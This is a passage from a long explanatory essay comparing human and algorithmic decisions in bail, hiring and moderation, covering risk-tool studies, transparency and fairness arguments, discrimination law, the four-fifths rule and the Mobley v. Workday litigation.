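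Finally, the recorded outcome may be a biased measure of the real one, as arrests may have been in the COMPAS data. Suppose a court releases 100 people from each of two neighborhoods, and 30 from each commit a new crime. Police patrol the first neighborhood more heavily and arrest 20 of its offenders, but only 10 from the second. A tool trained on arrests will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as likely to reoffend. A judge who considers the two groups equally likely to reoffend is right, but the tool will look more accurate when both are checked against arrest records. Critics cited in HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* argue that biased policing has distorted risk scores in this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that measure failure to appear in court, which depends much less on where the police patrol.

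### Learning from lenient judges

A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and different colleagues is the best-known attempt to overcome these obstacles. It used five years of New York City cases, about 758,000 of which involved a pretrial release decision. The law there restricted judges to predicting what defendants would do if released, which reduces the problem of omitted payoffs. The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and compared its choices with the judges'.

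To deal with selective labels, they used the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges get similar defendants. As a simplified example of why this helps, suppose each judge gets 1,000 defendants.

| | Released | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 120 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 100 |
| Lenient judge's 900, without the 100 the model rates riskiest | 800 | 70 |

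The strict judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient one and prevented 20 failures to appear. The model would have prevented 50 by jailing the same number. These outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 900 defendants. But the method can't show what the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed would have done if released. For such defendants, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much the judges had known that wasn't in the files.

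In the simulations, the model's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, so robberies did not necessarily fall by a quarter, but every category of crime fell, including violent crime. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. There was room to reduce them, since *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates in New York to the disparate impact of release decisions.

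The judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed additional people from every level of risk instead of simply applying a lower threshold, which meant jailing many who would have come back to court.

Judges made many of their errors by giving too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the accusation was serious. For example, a man with a long record of missing court dates might go home because his latest arrest was for shoplifting, while a first-time defendant accused of robbery might go to jail. Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, calls this "Current Offense Bias" and considers it related to availability bias, the habit of judging how likely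 something is by how easily it comes to mind.

### Why a copy of the judges did better than the judges

In the same study, a model trained to predict judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, even though it had learned everything from them.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with a 40% risk of failing to appear and 100 with a 20% risk. She generally jails the riskier group and releases the safer one, but when she is tired she does the opposite. She ends up jailing 80 of the riskier group and 20 of the safer one. Of the 100 people she releases, 24 fail to appear (8 of the 20 riskier ones and 16 of the 80 safer ones). A model trained on her decisions learns only that the riskier group usually goes to jail. It recommends jailing all 100 of them and releasing the safer 100, of whom 20 would fail to appear. The model would jail as many people as she does but get a better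 result, because it applies her usual rule every time.

But her exceptions may have had nothing to do with fatigue. Perhaps she could tell that those 20 riskier defendants were reliable and that those 20 safer ones were about to leave town. If she was right about all of them, nobody she released would fail to appear, and the copy would do much worse than she did. So a copy does better than the judge only if her departures from her usual pattern do more harm than good. The New York result suggests that this was true of the judges as a group, even if some of them noticed useful things in court.

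This argument favors a model that copies judges only if the alternative is the judges themselves. Such a model still makes the errors that judges share, such as giving too much weight to the current charge. A model trained on what defendants did has a better chance of avoiding those errors too, provided that the outcome data are reliable.

Inconsistency in human decisions can help a model trained on them to correct a bias, according to a theory in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*. Suppose a recruiter underrates applicants from a certain college. If she never hires any, her employer never learns how well they work, and a model trained on its records can't correct her mistake. If she is erratic and hires a few, the model can learn from how they perform. The larger the bias, the less inconsistency is needed, but the conditions for removing a bias completely are extreme. Similarly,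 if a language model that screens job applications agrees with the recruiter's past choices, that is no evidence that it is right about the people she rejected.

### Mistakes that no permitted aim can explain

The judges' emphasis on the current charge might not be a mistake. Whatever the law requires her to consider, a judge could believe that people accused of serious crimes should wait in jail even if they are likely to come to court. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) asks what researchers can establish about a judge's predictions without knowing her aims.

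If a judge may care directly about every fact in the file, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way had they been released, then any set of decisions is compatible with perfect prediction. Rambachan therefore assumes that only a few specified characteristics, such as race and age, can affect how bad the judge considers each kind of mistake. Everything else in the file, and anything she notices in court, can affect her decision only by helping her predict how the defendant will behave.

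Under this assumption, a judge who predicts accurately applies a single risk threshold to all defendants of the same race and age. In any risk group, the defendants she releases should then have an average risk at or below that threshold, and those she jails should have an average risk at or above it. The test checks whether judges break this pattern.

Suppose that 45% of the people a judge releases from the riskiest tenth of defendants fail to appear. She also sees 100 people of the same race and age with much safer records, and jails 40 of them. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 such people, and 9 fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed to appear, that makes at most 19 in every 100. Of the 60 whom this judge released, 7 failed to appear, so at most 12 of the 40 she jailed would have. She is therefore jailing people whose average risk is at most 30% while releasing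 others whose average risk is 45%, which neither private information nor any aim based on race and age can justify.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each, between November 2008 and November 2013. These are the numbers of judges who failed it.

| What may affect the judge's aims | Before correction | After correction |
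|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The correction is necessary because testing 25 judges will produce some false alarms. Rambachan's estimate that "at least 20%" of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the lowest figure, five of the 25 busiest judges. It is a minimum because the test misses any mistake that could be explained by a permitted aim. The test still found mistakes when it allowed judges to care about whether a charge was a felony, which weakens the most natural defense of their emphasis on the current charge. But judges could also care about differences between felonies, such as burglary and murder.

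For every judge who failed the uncorrected test, the largest violation involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth. The researchers found no violations when they tested only the middle of the risk range. The judges' decisions implied that they saw too little difference between the safest and riskiest defendants, which fits the earlier finding about the 48% and 75% risks. When the test allowed judges' aims to depend on defendants' race and age, the largest violation involved Black defendants for nine of the 12 judges.

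Some of these apparent mistakes could reflect aims that aren't in the records. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of a judge who is more reluctant to jail parents of small children. If those parents also miss court more often, she may knowingly release riskier people. When the researchers counted new arrests as well as failures to appear, the share of judges with detectable mistakes rose to at least 64%, but some of the increase may come from bias in how police make arrests.

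Rambachan's results also give less support to replacing judges than the 2018 simulations might suggest. He argues that the earlier study had to assume that all the judges had the same aims and equally good private information, and he lets both vary from judge to judge. His worst-case measure of social welfare combines failures to appear with the detention rate. By that measure, using an algorithm only for the very safe and very risky defendants about whom a judge makes mistakes would do at least as well as that judge, and up to 20% better. Automating all the decisions could make the result up to 25% worse, depending on how bad one thinks it is to jail somebody needlessly. All of these estimates use cases heard before New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges could set bail.

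A model built for research may also be better than the tools courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score, the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than unaided judges' decisions and would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

### Ordinary people against COMPAS

Laboratory experiments avoid two of the obstacles. Researchers choose past defendants whose later records they have, and they ask participants only for a prediction, so other aims shouldn't matter. But the participants are usually members of the public, and the outcome is still a new arrest or a return to prison.

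In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. The participants predicted which defendants would commit another crime within two years. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), their pooled answers were right 67% of the time and the court software COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

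Later papers often give a lower figure for people. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, for example, reports 62% for people and 65% for COMPAS. The 62% is the average over individual answers, while the 67% comes from combining about 20 people's answers for each defendant, which cancels out some individual errors. The 62% is the better guide to how one person deciding alone compares with COMPAS.

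Dartmouth also reports that the participants and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. If this figure refers to the participants' pooled answers, the crowd and COMPAS disagreed on 308 people. The crowd was right on 670 defendants and COMPAS on 652, so the crowd was right in about 163 of the disagreements and COMPAS in about 145. A disagreement therefore gave almost no indication of which was right. When they agreed, they were right about 73% of the time.

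The two also made similar errors. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that both had a false positive rate of nearly 40% for Black defendants and under 30% for white ones. A formula using only age and number of prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the 2018 study had made the task unusually easy for people by telling them after every answer whether they had been right. They repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of defendants, and gave this feedback to only some participants. For two of the sets, both from Broward County, the percentages of correct predictions were as follows.

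| | Any new arrest | New arrest for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |

Feedback made a large difference to people's predictions of violent crime. All the participants were told repeatedly how rare arrests for it were, but they still predicted too many until they saw which of their own predictions were wrong. COMPAS's 89% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, since a person could match it by always predicting no arrest.

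Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think Dressel and Farid's participants probably did well only because they got feedback. The table supports this only in part, because removing the feedback on the original task lowered people's scores by just two percentage points. The even base rate probably mattered more, because overestimating risk lowers people's scores much less when nearly half of defendants are rearrested.

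The researchers also gave some participants ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, for the two datasets that included them. People hardly improved, but statistical models became better at ranking defendants by risk. In one of these datasets, the half of defendants whom people considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, while a random half would have included about 50%. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, an existing risk tool, and 80% for the researchers' own model. Scientific American reported that Dressel and Farid's side did not accept the new findings. But Biswas and colleagues also gave participants no immediate feedback in an experiment also published in 2020, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these participants too were considerably less accurate than Dressel and Farid's.

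Judges work under conditions more like those of the participants who got no feedback, and they must also deal with irrelevant information that the experiments left out. Any feedback they do get is one-sided, because a judge may learn that a defendant she released committed a crime but can never learn whether one she jailed would have. Experience could therefore make her stricter without making her more accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts record judges' risk estimates and regularly show them how often the people they rated as high-risk reoffended.

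### When there is no outcome to check

Nothing that happens after someone posts the pet caption can prove that it was hateful. Complaints show that it offended people, and silence may mean only that few people saw it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention similar difficulties in law, where no later event shows whether an opinion was legally correct or an award of damages was appropriate.

When a rule exists, "right" can mean following it. Posner and Saran could say that GPT-5 chose the correct state's law in the car accident case because Wyoming's rule already determined the answer. This standard works less well when a rule's wording and purpose conflict, as they apparently did for the pet caption.

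Being right can also mean that the reviewer reached the decision in a defensible way. For the pet post, this would include considering what else the caption might mean and giving the real reason for the decision. Two reviewers could do all this and still disagree about a borderline joke, and nobody could show that either had made a mistake.

We can still detect some mistakes. If a model removes a post on Monday and keeps an identical one on Tuesday, under the same rule and in the same context, at least one of the decisions is wrong, however we define "hateful". But consistency is not enough, since a model that left the pet caption up every time would pass this test.

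The lack of an outcome also changes what an error rate means. To calculate a moderation model's false positive rate, a platform needs a list of harmless posts, and it can get one only by treating somebody's labels as the truth. In the earlier example of 100 labelers, a majority of the whole pool would leave the pet post up, while a typical jury with equal numbers of Black and white members would remove it. If a model removes the post, the platform will record a false positive if it uses the majority's label and a correct decision if it uses the jury's.

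## Should people and models be held to the same standard?

When no outcome can show whether a decision was right, people often ask for an explanation instead, and many ask for a better one from a model than from a person. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy any artificial intelligence system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, which is more than anyone asks of a loan officer.

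Philosophers have argued about this difference mainly in terms of transparency, meaning how well outsiders can find out the reasons for a decision. Only some of their arguments also apply to fairness.

### Are people less opaque than models?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold models to an unrealistic standard because they overrate the transparency of people. A critic of their view, Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces it to two premises and a conclusion:

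1. Opaque models are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque models should be more transparent.
3. The worry is therefore a mistake.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from research on how people decide. People can nearly always give reasons for their decisions, but they often construct them afterward. A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later cite her income as the reason for approving the loan. Appeals reveal little of this in court decisions, because higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

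Premise 2 depends on what an explanation is for. Someone who asks why Mary stayed home on Saturday wants to hear that she is saving for a house, not which of her neurons fired. Zerilli and colleagues think that a rejected applicant needs the same kind of answer and that models can often supply it. For example, a car insurer's model could list the factors that raised a driver's premium, or show that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Requiring an account of the model's inner workings as well would demand something nobody gets from a person.

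Hill's summary makes them sound more hostile to transparency than they are. They support a legal right to an explanation, and they think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a model decides. They would even accept a stricter standard for models that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Presumably the idea is that nobody should settle for human performance once a tool can beat it, though it seems odd to set a harder test for the better decider.

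In 2022 the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave two arguments for asking more of models than of people. One is that some failures can be explained only by a system's design. Before the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people, software on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. That explains the software's action but doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash. Investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Engineers can usually inspect and change a program's design, but neuroscientists can't do the same for a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people have a default reason to make a model more transparent than a person if they can do so at reasonable cost.

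They also argue that some models have no reasons anyone could state. An image classifier may rely on a number it gets by multiplying and dividing the values of several pixels, which corresponds to no belief about dogs or anything else. Researchers can describe a simpler approximation in words, but they can't be sure that it matches what the model computes. This is a less convincing case for a double standard, because people's explanations don't reliably match how they decide either. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, though it affected their rulings. The argument may be a better reason not to use such a model at all.

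Hill grants that models may be as transparent as people but disputes premise 2, arguing that what matters is how dangerous the hidden processes are. "Humans will continue to be racist in predictable ways," Hill writes, while a model may be racist in new ways that nobody knows to look for. Hidden human processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, but those of models vary with their data and purpose and can change quickly. Hill denies that this is a double standard, because a new and equally unpredictable kind of human would also have to meet the stricter test.

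Hill's argument supports closer scrutiny of new and complicated models, but it gives little reason to single out an old formula. A nine-factor bail score that works the same way every year is more predictable than most judges, and the gaps between asylum judges show that human decisions are not very uniform.

### From transparency to fairness

The argument about transparency has a parallel for fairness: models are at least as fair as the people they would replace, so it is a mistake to demand that they be fairer. The claim that models are at least as fair needs evidence for each model, setting and measure of fairness. The New York simulations support it for one bail model, but Kentucky's experience shows that a tool can widen a racial gap once judges start using it.

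The argument from the Boeing crash applies well here. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, discusses a model that chose patients for a program of extra medical care and underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care, and Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races because of disparities in who sought and received care. An explanation in terms of reasons, such as "we expect this patient's costs to be low," would have been true and sounded harmless, and only someone who knew what the model had been built to predict could have seen the problem.

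The argument that models are black boxes matters less when the standard concerns outcomes, since anyone with the records can count how many people a model rejects from each group without understanding how it works. Opacity is an obstacle mainly when the standard concerns reasons, such as whether the model used something as a stand-in for race.

One argument for a single standard is that an applicant who is refused a loan suffers the same harm whether a person or a model made the decision, though she may resent the model's refusal more. Another is that a stricter standard for models can keep worse human decisions in place, because it can rule out a model that decides more fairly than the people it would replace.

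| | Loan officers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected from group A | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly rejected from group B | 150 | 120 |
| Gap in error rates | 15 points | 6 points |

If a regulator caps the gap at 5 points for models and sets no cap for people, the bank can't use the model and keeps its officers. Another 150 creditworthy people then go without loans, 120 of them from the group the cap was supposed to help. The bank might instead adjust the model until it passes, in which case the strict rule would have done some good. Much depends on how much the adjustment costs and whether the bank would rather make it or give up on the model.

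### One model, many employers

A biased recruiter mostly harms people who apply to one firm, but many firms can buy the same model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company that had job applicants play online games and used the results to recommend some of them to employers. The study uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

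The models recommended against 41.8% of applications. If ten employers each rejected people independently at that rate, all ten would reject about one applicant in 6,100. Among people who applied to ten positions, one in 25 (4%) received no recommendations. When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, at least one model recommended each applicant, which suggests that applying for the wrong jobs doesn't fully explain these rejections.

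Repeated rejection also has mechanical causes. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so failing at one company meant failing at the others that used the same model. Game results were also reused for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was almost exactly what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the applications were fictitious, and real applicants probably differ more in ways that many employers would notice.

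Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people out of work. Suppose three people apply to two firms, which hire one person each. One applicant goes without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If we know nothing about how the rankings came about, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of being that person either way. Even under a shared ranking, someone rejected by the first firm can be hired by the second, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the second firm's list.

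They argue that sharing one algorithm doesn't clearly leave groups worse off either. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture of algorithms may not. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, while a mixture still could by chance.

This is a good answer to the claim that sharing an algorithm destroys jobs, but a weaker answer to the complaint of the person at the bottom of the ranking. Hedden and Raghavan note that the order in which firms hire can change who gets a job when their rankings differ, but not when they share one. A person whom the shared ranking places too low will therefore be left out again next year, whichever firm hires first.

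Zerilli and colleagues don't think scale justifies a special rule for machines. They would also scrutinize a supreme court more closely because its rulings bind a whole country. On this view, a company that screens applicants for 156 employers should face a stricter test than a recruiter at one of them, and so should a consultant whose advice all 156 followed.

Uniformity also makes a model easier to test and repair. The researchers had the models judge more than three million people again for 1,746 jobs, which nobody could ask a recruiter to do. Fixing a shared model also changes every later decision it makes, while a court that finds a common mistake among its judges has to persuade each of them. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that we are more responsible for what we design than for what other people decide. This is a reason to give developers a duty to test and repair their models, but it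 doesn't make a given amount of unfairness worse when a model causes it.

A model has no motives to condemn or excuse. Zerilli and colleagues think this, if anything, counts in the machine's favor, since penalties for officials exist to counter temptations a machine doesn't have. But the people behind a model do have motives. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the developers of the medical model may have chosen cost deliberately, because the health system wanted to save money. In that case the fault was in the health system's aim, and a better proxy for patients' needs would not have served that aim.

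### Comparing a model with a bureaucracy

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think it is a mistake to compare a model with an individual's mind. Companies and colleges seldom let one person decide whom to hire or admit. They use written rules, files, several people with different roles, and sometimes appeals. Bureaucracy developed partly because individuals are inconsistent and hard to understand, and a model often replaces part of that bureaucracy.

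The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that institutions require reasons because "human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error." Her argument reverses the implication of premise 1 of the double-standard argument. If people are opaque, and institutions respond by making them give reasons and hear objections, then an equally opaque model needs similar safeguards. A company can't justify removing an applicant's right to appeal on the grounds that a recruiter can't describe her own thoughts accurately.

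The chapter also uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decisions. Some are inconsistent, as when two identical applicants get different answers on different days. Others lack a good basis, as when a coach always picks runners by the color of their sneakers. Software removes the inconsistency, but it can still apply a baseless rule like the coach's in every case.

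| What the software does | Example | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Applies rules that people wrote | Assessing who needs a state-paid caregiver | An assessor records "no foot problems" for an amputee |
| Copies people's past judgments | Grading essays | The model rewards sophisticated vocabulary, whether or not the argument makes sense |
| Predicts an outcome | Admitting the students with the highest predicted grades | The college ignores need, character and its other aims |

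The amputee's case involved no machine learning. A caseworker with some discretion could have seen that the answer was absurd, but the form had no place to record that. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years because of faulty software. Such cases support a standard that applies to the decision, whether a person or a machine applied the rule: the person affected should be able to learn the grounds and correct the facts.

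Real bureaucracies often fall short of this. The chapter cites research on American housing authorities, whose rules put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, usually without explanation. To build a model, the officials would have had to say what they were trying to achieve. Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that committees and appeals remove much bias. So a fair test compares the institution as it works now with the same institution using the model.

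### Intent, treatment and effects

Discrimination law also applies mostly to the institution, and it seldom distinguishes a clerk's decision from a computer's. But it contains several tests, and some are better suited to models than others.

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has required proof of discriminatory purpose to show a violation, so unequal effects alone are not enough to strike down a court's use of a risk assessment tool. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers, allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment claim, an applicant argues that the employer treated her worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In a disparate impact claim, she argues that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes her group. The employer can defend the practice as job-related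 and necessary, but the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well with less disparate impact.

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination is less favorable treatment on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin, and proving it does not require showing intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

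| What the test turns on | Applied to a recruiter | Applied to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | She may hide her motives or be unaware of them | It has none, so a court must look at the people who built or chose it |
| Treatment | Testers can send matched applications, but she may vary from day to day | Testers can change one trait and run the same application again |
| Effects | One recruiter may handle too few cases to show a pattern | There may be thousands of cases, if someone kept the records |

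Tests of treatment are easy to apply to a model but also easy to pass, because developers can leave out the protected trait. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, the software company Workday says its hiring technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. COMPAS didn't take race as an input either, and its error rates still differed by race. A model can pick up the same information from other inputs that correlate with the trait.

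Using a protected trait such as sex in a model can be unlawful even when it improves accuracy. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. Chouldechova suggested setting a separate threshold for each group to reduce differences in error rates, but in the United States, Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. A developer can still look for another model that predicts about as well and excludes fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

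European law has also dealt with opacity in decisions made by people. In 1989 the same court considered a Danish employer whose pay system nobody could understand. It held that once women showed they earned less on average, across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could put the burden of proof on an employer who can't explain a model's scores, without any special rule for machines.

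### The four-fifths rule

US agencies have used a rule of thumb since 1978 to measure effects in hiring. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and look more closely if the result is below four-fifths, or 0.8. Suppose an employer selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white ones. The ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, so the agencies would look more closely at that employer.

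The gap should also be too large to blame on chance. Investigators pool the two groups, which gives an overall selection rate of 50%, and divide the gap by its standard error:

z = (0.60 − 0.40) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.83

A z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. With 4 of 10 and 6 of 10 selected, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be only 0.89. Small samples like this are one reason it is hard to establish anything about a single recruiter.

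The rule is a loose form of demographic parity, so it takes no account of whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. Its result also depends on comparing selection rates rather than rejection rates. An employer who accepts 90% of one group and 98% of another passes, with a ratio of 0.92, despite rejecting the first group at five times the rate of the second. Failing the rule doesn't make a practice illegal, since the employer can still try to justify it.

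The result can also depend on what the employer counts as one decision. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 75 | 65 | 1.15 |
| Both jobs | 105 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.91 |

A hiring system can look fair overall while disadvantaging a group of applicants for particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found this pattern in the pymetrics data. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines, however, apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to analyze, 17.6% failed both parts of the adverse impact test, and 10.6% still failed after a correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of Black applicants'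 applications went to positions with adverse impact against them.

The company had aimed to remove bias from every model before use, and outside researchers who inspected seven of the models found that they had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Evidently, a model that passes a test in development can still fail it with real applicants. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, though, so the figures could differ for the rest. The data also can't show whether recruiters working without the models would have done better.

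### Is a model's discrimination easier to prove?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A recruiter accused of bias can offer a plausible reason for each rejection, and may believe it. With an algorithm, investigators can examine which outcome the developers chose to predict, which inputs they allowed and which past cases they used. They can also change an application and see whether the score changes. Kleinberg and colleagues say this depends on rules that require companies to keep the data and let investigators see them.

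The pymetrics study shows how much researchers can learn under those conditions, but such conditions are rare. The company supplied the data by agreement, and the researchers' access ended in December 2025. Hedden and Raghavan agree that discrimination may be easier to find when everyone uses one algorithm, because outcomes follow directly from a single ranking. With many algorithms, the causes are much harder to separate. Hill's worry also applies, since an investigator can test only for the kinds of discrimination she has thought of.

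*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows the practical difficulties. Derek Mobley and others allege that Workday's software discriminated against them when they applied for jobs with its customers. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people with age claims join as a group, and more than 15,000 have. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability.

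Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. It says that two companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that employers make the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data handed over in the case contain no ages.

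The court has not ruled on these arguments, and some may fail. But if Workday is right about the data, a company that never records age can truthfully say that its model does not use age, and the people suing it will struggle to show the model's effects by age. A vendor and an employer can also each blame the other. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, so employers there cannot defend themselves by blaming a vendor's AI.

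### American law in December 2026

*Mobley* is still undecided, with a hearing on both requests set for March 9, 2027. Much of the case depends on whether the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, and not only employees, sue over discriminatory effects. HR Dive reports that Workday cited two federal appeals court decisions holding that it does not. The California judge allowed the claims anyway and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused in July 2026 to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. An appeals court could still reverse the ruling after judgment.

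On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact, which tests practices by their effects, in enforcing civil rights law. The commission had earlier supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, as those in *Mobley* are doing. But they no longer have the help of the agency's investigators, which matters most when the evidence is on a company's servers.

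Some laws set a separate standard for models. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year, but has no such requirement for human recruiters. Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination." Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, calling the term unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports.

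Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The new version, signed on May 14, 2026, applies to decisions from January 1, 2027 and drops the duty of care. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the new law focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Companies will have procedural duties for models that they don't have for their staff. An applicant who thinks a model discriminated against her will have to prove it under the same general laws she would use against a recruiter.

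## What do people count as fair, and do they ask the same of machines?

New York City and Colorado have given employers duties for their models that they don't have for their human recruiters. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to find out whether the public makes a similar distinction. Some studies ask people which formal criterion of fairness they would choose. Others describe the same decision once as a person's and once as a machine's, and compare the reactions.

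### The criteria people choose

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to infer people's criteria for fairness from their choices. They hired 100 online workers to judge tools that predict crime and another 100 to judge tools that predict skin cancer. Each test showed ten imaginary people, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two algorithms that were equally accurate overall. The worker picked the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory.

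This simplified version has five defendants in each of two groups. Three defendants in group A and one in group B later reoffend.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in group A | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Flagged in group B | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mistakes in group A | 1 | 0 |
| Mistakes in group B | 1 | 2 |

Someone who cares about demographic parity will pick Algorithm 1, which flags only members of group A. Someone who wants the same accuracy for each group will pick Algorithm 2, which makes all its mistakes in group B.

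People answer inconsistently, so a single choice is weak evidence of which criterion they follow. The researchers' software started with four criteria: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. It assigned each a 25% chance of being the one the worker followed and updated the chances after every answer. Suppose followers of demographic parity would pick Algorithm 1 70% of the time, and followers of the other three would pick it 40% of the time on average. If a worker picks Algorithm 1, the chance that she follows demographic parity rises from 25% to 37%. The software selected each new test to distinguish between the criteria that were still plausible. In simulations it needed about 20 tests, while tests chosen at random took at least 600.

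Demographic parity matched the responses of 80% of the workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, with a probability above 80% for each of these workers. No other criterion matched more than 4%. The researchers had expected most people to want equal error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

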